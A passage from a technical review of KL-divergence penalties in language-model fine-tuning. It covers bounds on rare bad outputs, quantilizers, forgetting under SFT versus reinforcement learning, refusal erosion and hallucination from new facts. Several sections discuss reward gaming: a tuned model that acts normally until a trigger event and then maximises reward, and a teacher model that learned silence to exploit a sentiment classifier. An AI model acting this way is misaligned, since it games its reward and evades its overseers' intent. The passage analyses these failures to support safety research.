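The bound applies to one prompt, while training programs usually report an average over many. Suppose the average is 0.01 nats and p is 0.1% on every prompt. If the divergence is spread evenly, q is at most 0.8% on every prompt. The same average also allows 1 nat on one prompt in a hundred and none on the others, and q can reach 22% on that one prompt. It even allows 6.9 nats on one prompt in about 690, where the bad output could be certain.

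When the divergence is concentrated on a few prompts, a particular topic or phrase could draw a bad answer every time while the average divergence looked harmless. Concentration does not raise the overall rate of bad outputs, which is highest when the divergence is spread evenly. The average also covers only the prompts in the set. The leakage that Usama and Qadir found under penalties on training prompts occurred on other inputs, where nothing limited the divergence.

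A small average divergence per token is a weaker guarantee, because the divergences add up over an answer. *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives a limit of T · ε on the total divergence for an answer of T tokens when each token may diverge by up to ε. An average of 0.01 nats per token is 5 nats over 500 tokens. For p = 0.1%, that raises the ceiling on q to about 80%. The model can use nearly all of the 5 nats on the first few words, where an answer turns towards compliance or refusal, and then continue much as the reference model would from the same opening.

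Controls on single tokens don't necessarily fix this. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers the divergence between the model being trained and the version that generated the answers. Some programs mask tokens whose probabilities have moved too far, leaving them out of the update. Masking doesn't change either model's probabilities, so the excess divergence remains. The paper proposes excluding the entire answer from the update instead.

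### Capping the probability ratio

A KL cap is weak against rare events because KL is an average of log-ratios. A large ratio on an answer the tuned model gives 4% of the time adds little to that average. Capping the ratio itself would instead prevent any answer from becoming more than, say, ten times as likely as under the reference model.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, limit how much more likely any output can become. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the reference model's possible answers by score, keeps the highest-scoring answers that together make up a tenth of the probability, and discards the rest. It then samples from the answers it kept in their original proportions. No answer can become more than ten times as likely, so a bad output with a probability of 0.1% under the reference model can reach 1% at most, even if it has the highest score.

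Such a quantilizer has a reverse KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The table compares it with a model that a developer knows nothing about except that its reverse KL is at most 2.3 nats.

| Probability under the reference model | Highest under a tenfold ratio cap | Highest under a 2.3-nat KL cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 43% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 20% |

The ratio cap also limits expected harm of any kind, because if no output becomes more than ten times as likely, average harm can grow at most tenfold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives this as the central guarantee and adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way. The developer does not need to know what the harm is, only that the reference model rarely causes it.

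Developers of language models already use best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. If 0.1% of the reference model's answers are bad, the best of ten has just under a 1% chance of being bad, because at least one of the ten must be bad for that to happen. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the reverse KL between best-of-n sampling and the reference model is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for ten samples. A KL cap of 1.4 nats, with no other constraint, would allow a model to give bad answers up to 29% of the time.

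Much of the purpose of reinforcement learning is to make rare good answers common, and a ratio cap limits how far it can do so. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, a tenfold cap holds the success rate to 10%, whereas a KL cap of 2.3 nats would let it rise to 64%.

The cap also has to cover the whole answer, because a limit of 1.01 on each token's ratio permits a ratio of about 145 over 500 tokens. Limits on single tokens can also block harmless changes to rare tokens and let through large shifts on common ones, a problem *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) takes up from earlier work. A cap of 2 would block a rise in a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.03% but allow a rise from 40% to 80%. *FlashREINFORCE* instead applies the two-outcome KL from the start of this section, with the sampled token as one outcome and all other tokens as the other, and discards answers whose average KL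 is too high.

The factors also multiply when decisions are repeated. If a system quantilizes two decisions at 10% each, a harmful pair can become a hundred times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do poorly, along with cases where typical actions already have very good or very bad consequences.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee is useful only if there is also a limit to how far the score can underestimate an action's true value. Without that limit, plain imitation of the demonstrations has the best guarantee. Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. On the true objective, they beat reinforcement learning in all three tasks but had mixed results against imitation. The strictest quantilizer,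 which copied the top 1% of play, did much better than imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so these experiments provide little evidence for its usefulness.

### When the reference model is an imitator

All of these limits are relative to the reference model, which developers usually trust because it learned from people. They want a tuned model that never does what those people would never do, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to a learned imitator may not ensure this.

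Part of the problem is that two small KL divergences, unlike two short distances, do not guarantee a small overall divergence. Suppose the people never take some action and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL from the people to the imitator, the direction that pretraining minimises, is only 0.005 nats. A tuned model that also takes the action 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the people is infinite because the formula divides by their probability of zero.

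The larger argument has four premises:

- In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions that the people would never take, because its data can't rule them out.
- Reinforcement learning can find these actions and make them common if they are rewarded.
- Strategies that obtain nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program could describe them.
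- A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

Cohen and colleagues make this exact for an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that might have produced its data and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that predicts the people well can be modified to switch to maximising reward once a certain event occurs. If the event has never occurred, both programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favour the original. The modified program is Δ bits longer, so it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.

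A tuned model that behaves normally until the event and then maximises reward therefore has a divergence of roughly Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. This total stays the same however long the model goes on acting and however safe the people were. Collecting more data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, which lengthens the clause, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

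The theorem gives no value for Δ, but the value matters. If the clause took 100 bytes of code, that would be 800 bits, or about 555 nats. A limit of 20 nats over the model's whole period of operation would exclude it, but a limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow it after about 55,000 tokens, which a long-running agent can easily produce. So the result is a much bigger problem for penalties that set a rate of divergence than for those that set a small fixed total.

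Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The original Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positively a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The teacher had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token episode. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides had fallen silent, the original Mixtral predicted more silence, so the teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty turns and almost none afterwards. With 10 nats, it used the budget the same way but only partly succeeded in producing silence.

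Fine-tuning made the transcripts worse, though not dramatically. GPT-3.5 preferred the untuned teacher's transcripts to those of the 20-nat version 89% of the time and to those of the 10-nat version 85% of the time. In longer episodes with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

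They infer from this that the tuned model had moved further from human conversation than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the reference model shows it at least once in about 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers are silent so often. But they did not check the training data, and web text contains broken transcripts and blank templates as well as real lessons. The experiment also does not test the premise that reward-maximising strategies in general are simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward.

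Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible models put an action at 20%, 5% and zero, the imitator puts it at zero. If the set includes the true model of the people being imitated, the imitator never gives any action more probability than they do. The KL from the tuned model to the imitator is then at least as large as the KL from the tuned model to the people, so capping the first also caps the second. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

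The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. Under the theory, these requests become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because the models may share a blind spot. They also accept that limiting a system to what people might do could keep it from far exceeding human ability.

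Cohen and colleagues concede that no language model is a Solomonoff inductor, but answer that a flaw in ideally careful reasoning should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful. That is a reason for suspicion, not evidence about a particular model. The argument is also not a case against imitation itself, and Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. On this view, the danger comes from optimising a reward on top of the imitator, which makes it worth seeking out outputs that the imitator would almost never sample.

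Switching to another divergence doesn't necessarily help. A cap on total variation can allow actions that were impossible under the reference model, whereas any finite reverse KL keeps them impossible. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the best model under such a cap raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, which are the actions to worry about when the reward is wrong.

### Bad outputs that are already common

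Even a perfect imitator of trustworthy people would repeat their mistakes, and an ordinary base model makes many more. These include false birthdays, which a well-calibrated base model must sometimes produce, according to Kalai and Vempala's lower bound. For such errors p is large, so the divergence bound rules out very little. In the earlier worked example, the reference model answered wrongly 40% of the time, and a reverse KL of 0.1 nats allows the tuned model to be wrong up to 62% of the time.

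The inequality also limits how far the error rate can fall. With the same 0.1 nats, a 40% error rate cannot fall below 19%, however good the reward is. Removing a bad output completely takes at least −ln(1 − p) nats, where p is its initial probability. That is 0.001 nats for a fault with p = 0.1% and 0.51 nats for one with p = 40%. A tight cap on divergence therefore allows fine-tuning to eliminate rare faults but not common ones.

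## Whether drift from the reference model predicts forgetting

A model fine-tuned on chemistry questions may get worse at programming or stop refusing dangerous requests, even though the fine-tuning data contained neither. A popular explanation attributes all such losses to drift: the further the model's output probabilities move on the new task, the more knowledge and safe behaviour it loses elsewhere. If this is right, developers could track a single measure of drift during training instead of retesting every old ability.

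The explanation combines three claims: drift correlates with forgetting, keeping drift low prevents forgetting, and an explicit KL penalty is what keeps drift low. None of them follows from the others. For example, a high learning rate could cause both drift and forgetting, and a model could stay close to its reference without any penalty.

### How well drift and forgetting correlate

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning on the language model, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For SFT, the worked answers in mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those in chemistry from GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different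 settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, programming and other abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, the reinforcement learning models' scores on these benchmarks barely fell, while the SFT models' scores fell a lot, especially after training on mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp losses.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a 4. Many different output distributions are therefore perfectly accurate, as is the case for most questions put to a language model. They pretrained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much its accuracy on clothes fell.

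On the digit images, the SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against forward KL. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse, at 0.34 to 0.58, as did changes in the network's internal activations, at 0.52 to 0.55. For the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

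In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between forgetting and KL. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The largest Llama model's average accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points after SFT on MMLU and rose by 0.2 points after GRPO. SFT on Countdown cut the same model's win rate on a test of ordinary conversation from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%.

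For the two smallest models, Chen and colleagues also estimated forward KL on the new task. Each cell below gives the KL, then the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

| | SFT on the model's own correct answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
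| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52. Its square, 0.27, is the figure to compare with Shenfeld and colleagues' R² of 0.71, although theirs comes from fitting a curve and this one from fitting a straight line.

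Pooling the tasks understates the link between KL and forgetting, because the KL values for Countdown are more than ten times larger than most of the others while the losses are not. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, on six runs each. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between GRPO and SFT. In four of the six rows, the SFT run with the larger KL forgot less, so KL distinguishes GRPO from SFT well but is poor at predicting which of two SFT runs forgot more.

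Other researchers already use KL in place of a forgetting test. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT moved a small mathematics model furthest from its reference and caused severe forgetting, while GRPO stayed close and preserved most abilities. It cites Shenfeld and colleagues in support of using average KL as a proxy for forgetting. The proxy is reasonable for comparing SFT with GRPO, but Chen and colleagues' results give little support for using it to choose between similar training runs.

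### Whether low drift prevents forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this claim by changing the training labels in the toy task. For each image, they calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the reference network's. This distribution keeps the network's probabilities for the correct labels, scaled up to sum to one. If the reference network labels a picture of a 4 as "4" 30% of the time, "8" 20% and other even digits 10% in total, the new labels are "4" half the time and "8" a third of the time. For one of their ordinary SFT runs, they labelled every even digit 0.

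SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as that network had shown. In this task, forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the network learned and not on the algorithm. This experiment is the best evidence that reducing drift prevents forgetting, but it used a three-layer image classifier.

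Language models have a close equivalent of the oracle labels. Sampling answers from the reference model and keeping only the correct ones gives, of all perfectly accurate distributions, the one with the smallest reverse KL from the reference model. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on data of this kind, the model's own correct answers, but it still caused heavy forgetting. In most cases the measured KL was also high, so training evidently did not reproduce the data's distribution. One likely reason is that the model trained twice on at most five sampled answers per prompt, which could have led it to memorize them.

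Even allowing for this, some runs fit the claim badly. Qwen lost 14 points on other tasks after SFT on its own correct MMLU answers, although its KL was only 3.0. Llama had a slightly higher KL of 4.1 after GRPO on the same task, but lost only 0.3 points. These are different models, and Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples. Still, a small KL on the new task did not guarantee that a model kept its other abilities.

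Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has explained how a shift on one task harms performance on another. But they found that the training steps that changed the toy network's outputs most also tended to move its weights in the direction that reduces accuracy on clothes.

### Why a model's own samples move it less

Suppose a reference model answers a question correctly in one sentence 40% of the time, correctly with a long derivation 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness raises the probability of both kinds of correct answer by the same factor. The resulting model gives 80% short answers and 20% long ones, a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. SFT on a textbook full of long derivations produces a model that gives only long answers, a reverse KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Both models are now always right, but the SFT model has also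 lost its usual short answers, with no gain in accuracy over the RL model.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. With a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty, policy-gradient training (the family that includes GRPO) converges to the distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model among those that are perfectly accurate. As β shrinks to zero, the optimum under a KL penalty approaches the same distribution. The proof assumes that the set of distributions the model can represent has a regular shape, which is not generally true of neural networks. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while the forgetting curve uses forward KL, which is infinite for a tuned model that never gives a wrong answer the reference model sometimes gave.

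Even this smallest reverse KL is large when the reference model rarely succeeds, so the fine-tuned model can stay close to the reference only on tasks that the reference can already partly do.

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, and it makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely. Either feature could account for the smaller drift. Shenfeld and colleagues separated them by comparing four methods on the chemistry task, and the smaller drift came from training on the model's own samples. A simplified form of REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm, trained only on the model's own correct answers, and it drifted and forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from pairs of good and bad answers, used wrong answers from another model and behaved like SFT.

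*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to individual training tokens. Each SFT step raises the score of the training token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. If the model is unsure, the decrease is spread over many tokens. If the model gives 98% probability to one token and the training text contains another, nearly all of the decrease falls on the token the model favored. Such conflicts are common in text written by others and rare in the model's own samples. Leaving the conflicting training tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

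Chen and colleagues study forgetting by looking at the shape of the model's distribution. Relative to the training target, SFT minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. The textbook intuition is that reverse KL should cause more forgetting, because it tends to concentrate on one peak of a distribution and neglect the others. They tested this in a simulation with bell curves, where one peak represents old knowledge and another the new task.

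The intuition held when the starting model had a single peak. By the time training had gained 0.9 of overlap with the new peak, the SFT-like objective had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak, and the reinforcement-like objective had lost 0.70. When the starting model already had two peaks, the SFT-like objective forgot more. It lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while the reinforcement-like objective moved the second peak towards its target and left the first nearly intact. With a lower learning rate, the SFT-like objective lost less but failed to learn the task.

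SFT shrinks the old peak because its data contain only the new task. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, with both peaks already in the right places, the best weight for the old one under this loss is zero. If the peaks barely overlap and the old one has 75% of the probability, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats, and it keeps falling until the old peak is gone. However, these simulations use a single distribution, so the new task can gain probability only if the old one loses it. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so making chemistry answers more likely doesn't by itself make programming answers less likely. Any such effect comes through the shared weights, which the simulations leave out.

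The practical lesson still holds despite this weakness. Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of each epoch and ran SFT on the correct ones. This matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting, so the samples can be slightly out of date.

### Where reinforcement learning still forgets

Training on the model's own samples helps less when the new task is far from anything the model already does. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the reinforcement-like objective also began to lose the old peak as the distance to the new one grew. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a near copy of the ParityMNIST experiment, where GRPO cut accuracy on clothes from 88.7% to 16.7%. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues had pretrained their network only on clothes, while Shenfeld and colleagues had already trained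 theirs on correct parity labels, which may explain much of the difference.

Kumar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on single tasks such as navigation and questions about medical pictures. After GRPO on the medical questions, the smallest model's score for counting objects in images dropped by 67%. Averages across all the benchmarks stayed roughly flat because scores in science and reasoning rose in the same runs. Chen and colleagues' losses are averages of this kind, so they could hide a similar drop. The risk is probably smaller for text, since four text-only models in Kumar and colleagues' experiments forgot far less.

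Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget parts of the task it is learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* used SFT to train the original model on the successful answers from GRPO runs without a KL penalty, either in the order GRPO produced them or shuffled. The GRPO order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. On programming problems, one Llama model's final success rate was on average 12.4 points below its best on each problem with the GRPO order, and 4.3 points below with shuffling. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer gets the same reward, so as the model improves, the problems it learns from keep changing and old successes drop out of the data.

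### What the explicit penalty adds

Shenfeld and colleagues' language models stayed close to their reference model without a penalty, so low drift does not require one. Chen and colleagues tested the penalty's effect directly by running GRPO with it (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). Learning and forgetting were about the same either way, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. They conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own samples, not because of the penalty.

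With rewards of 0 and 1, a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05 barely restrains the optimal policy. The result is therefore weaker evidence about strong penalties, and it provides little evidence about forgetting when drift is already low.

Where reinforcement learning does forget badly, a penalty on the training prompts has had mixed effects. Kumar and colleagues' medical task gives three comparisons, with one run for each setting:

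| Model | Worst benchmark loss, GRPO without penalty | Worst benchmark loss, GRPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67% | 36% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 57% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 13% | 53% |

Kumar and colleagues did better by penalising drift on 1,280 strings of random tokens. Across three tasks and three sizes of Qwen3-VL, no benchmark score fell by more than 9.1%. Their penalty compares the average embedding of the predicted next token (the vector that represents a token inside the model) instead of using KL divergence, so swapping one word for a near-synonym adds little to the penalty. The result agrees with Usama and Qadir's finding that separate prompts protect other behaviour better than training prompts do, but it is harder to reconcile with their finding that generic chat text hardly helped. Kumar and colleagues' theory also predicts that random strings will not protect abilities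 close to the trained task.

SFT causes more drift for a penalty to remove, but the results are no more consistent. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 5,000 invented news articles, with and without a KL penalty of strength 0.1. On Qwen2.5-3B, the mathematics score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty and to 36.2 with it, though the model learned less of the news with the penalty. On Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty and to 27.6 with it. On Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-following score fell from 85.3 to 68.1 without the penalty and to 64.9 with it.

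A lower learning rate preserved the 7B model's mathematics score better than the penalty did. That score stayed at 45.2, while the model's score on questions about the news rose from 15.5 to 36.3, compared with 40.1 under the penalty. These benchmarks mostly test skills, so they do not establish whether a penalty preserves individual facts.

### Refusals after training on checkable answers

Fine-tuning might erode safe habits in the same way as skills. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, among the tasks they did not train on, because fine-tuning often erodes refusals. But the losses they report average these two tests with three tests of other abilities. If both safety scores fell by 5 points and the other three rose by 3.3, the average would barely change. The near-zero losses after GRPO are therefore consistent with intact refusals but do not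 show that refusals stayed intact.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, address refusals directly, with a theory and measurements. The theory starts from the optimum under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by w = exp(reward/β). If s is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the change in the rate of safe answers is

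Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where both the covariance and the average are taken over the reference model's answers. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and that 80% of the rewarded answers are safe, compared with all of the others. The reference model is then safe 90% of the time. At β = 1, the optimum gives rewarded answers 73% of the probability, and the safe rate falls to 85%. If safety and reward are independent, the covariance is zero and the safe rate doesn't change at any β.

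Cho and colleagues argue that independence is plausible when the reward checks only mathematics or code. But the formula applies to one prompt at a time. A mathematics reward is the same for every answer to a request for bomb-making instructions, so the theory predicts no change in those answers, whatever happens in training. In real models, the answers can still change because all prompts share the same weights. The theory therefore leaves out the main way in which mathematics training could damage refusals.

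When independence fails, Cho and colleagues bound the change in the safe rate by the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound is loose at the settings they used. They trained their 32B model with β = 0.001, where the optimum puts nearly all probability on rewarded answers. If the reference model earns the reward half the time, the chi-squared divergence is 1, and the bound allows the safe rate to change by 100 percentage points.

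Cho and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models harmful requests from five test sets, before and after training on mathematics or code, and used a classifier to judge the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). Two models trained on mathematics by supervised fine-tuning gave harmful answers 24.8 percentage points more often than the model they started from.

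Some models became less safe, which is not visible in the average. On 1,000 BeaverTails requests, reinforcement learning raised the 32B model's harmful rate from 9.9% to 15.7%, well beyond sampling error. A 7B chat model's rate rose from 14.3% to 17.1%. A mathematics model's rate fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but it had refused few requests before training, and improvements like this one pull the average down. Models already trained to refuse, which developers would most want to protect, became slightly worse on this test.

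The comparison with SFT also does not isolate the training method, because other groups had trained the two SFT models on their own collections of worked solutions. Both models started from the same 32B chat model but gave harmful answers on BeaverTails 27.5% and 50.3% of the time, so the choice of data or settings made a large difference even within SFT. Cho and colleagues did not vary β, so their results support the view that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is fairly safe, but do not show that the KL penalty is the reason.

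## Hallucination caused by fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning can make a model hallucinate answers to questions it previously answered correctly. A divergence penalty should be best at preventing this kind of hallucination. In SFT, the best-studied cause is training on facts the model did not already know.

### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of solved examples. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

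| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right in every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right in some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but some samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the lower the model's accuracy on the test questions.

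A straight line fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned),

where both quantities are fractions of the training set. The damage included facts that the model had known very well. After training only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known ones was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

Early stopping avoids this damage mainly by ending training before the model has learned the new facts, so it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them.

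### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues looked for a way to add new facts without losing old ones. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and four kinds of fact: the country a place is in, a country's capital, and the language and country of origin of a creative work. They trained the model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts of the same four kinds. Since one such fact reveals little about another, a fall in accuracy on the held-out facts measures damage to existing knowledge.

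Under plain SFT, held-out accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two over the training data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on facts the model already knew, accuracy stayed at 96%, so the new facts caused the fall rather than fine-tuning itself.

Their remedy begins with one pass over the known facts. A frozen copy of the resulting model becomes the reference model, and training continues on the full mixture with the loss

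cross-entropy + λ · τ² · KL( softmax(z_ref/τ), softmax(z/τ) ),

averaged over the tokens of the training text. Here z stands for the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The penalty strength λ is 1. The temperature τ is 0.5, which has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling, so the penalty concentrates on the likeliest tokens. Held-out accuracy ended at 91%, about 2 points below the peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under plain SFT.

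It may seem odd that the model could learn the new facts at all, since the penalty also applies to them and the reference model did not know them. The arithmetic for a single prompt explains it. At the minimum of the loss, the probability q of the new answer satisfies

q = 1 − λτ · (q_τ − p_τ),

where q_τ and p_τ are the new answer's probabilities under the tuned and reference models after the temperature adjustment. The bracket cannot exceed 1 and λτ is 0.5, so q cannot fall below 50%. If the reference model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer, q settles at about 63%. The new answer is still the most probable one, and an accuracy test that takes the top answer gives full credit. The model may therefore hold its new facts less firmly than the 93.4% suggests, because such a test treats 63% and 99% alike.

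The choice of reference model matters too. When Kaplan and colleagues used the original model, before the first pass, as the reference, the tuned model learned new facts slowly and had the lowest held-out accuracy of any snapshot they tried. After the first pass, snapshots became worse references with each further pass, presumably because they had begun to lose facts themselves. These results support staying close to a lightly adapted model, which has learned the question format and little else, rather than to the base model.

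The benefit also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where held-out accuracy ended at about 95% with the penalty and 85% to 86% without it. The benefit was larger for facts that the model knew less securely. In the 1.5B model, accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from about 64% to 43% under plain SFT but only to 58% under self-distillation. The penalty made no difference for "weakly known" facts, which the model could rarely produce even before fine-tuning.

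### A test on instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, because most fine-tuning data do not consist of isolated facts. They used another language model to find factual content in the data, wrote questions about it, and tested the tuned models on 229 held-out questions about facts the model already knew well.

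| | Before training | Highest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 82.1% | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Training attention layers only | 81.7% | 86.0% | 86.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues report accuracy losses of 7.4 points for plain SFT and 1.7 for self-distillation. Both losses are measured from 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any of the three runs, which plain SFT reached after three passes. Compared with the model before training, plain SFT lost 2.6 points (six questions) and self-distillation gained 3.1 (seven questions). At the end of training, self-distillation answered 13 more of the 229 questions correctly than plain SFT did.

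The strong form of the claim about divergence control requires a tuned model to make fewer errors than the original, and the gain of seven questions meets that requirement. But it is weak support, because plain SFT had gained more by its third pass, with no penalty. The penalty did prevent the later decline. Stopping plain SFT after three passes would have kept slightly more facts than the penalty did, although answer quality on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, favored a fourth pass. On that test, self-distillation scored 52.3% and plain SFT 50.5%, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated tests of one model.

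### Output penalties and weight penalties

A developer could also try to preserve old facts by restricting changes to the weights instead of changes to the outputs. Kaplan and colleagues compared several such methods in the experiment with 16,000 facts, using the best setting they found for each.

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (shrinking all weights towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
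| Penalty on squared distance from the snapshot's weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

The squared-distance penalty is the same for any two weight changes of equal size, even if one changes many answers and the other changes none. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. This limits the form of the update, but the update can still disrupt the model's knowledge of old facts.

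EWC should do better, because it penalises changes to a weight according to how much that weight matters for old knowledge. It is in fact closely related to a KL penalty. For a small change Δ in the weights,

KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ,

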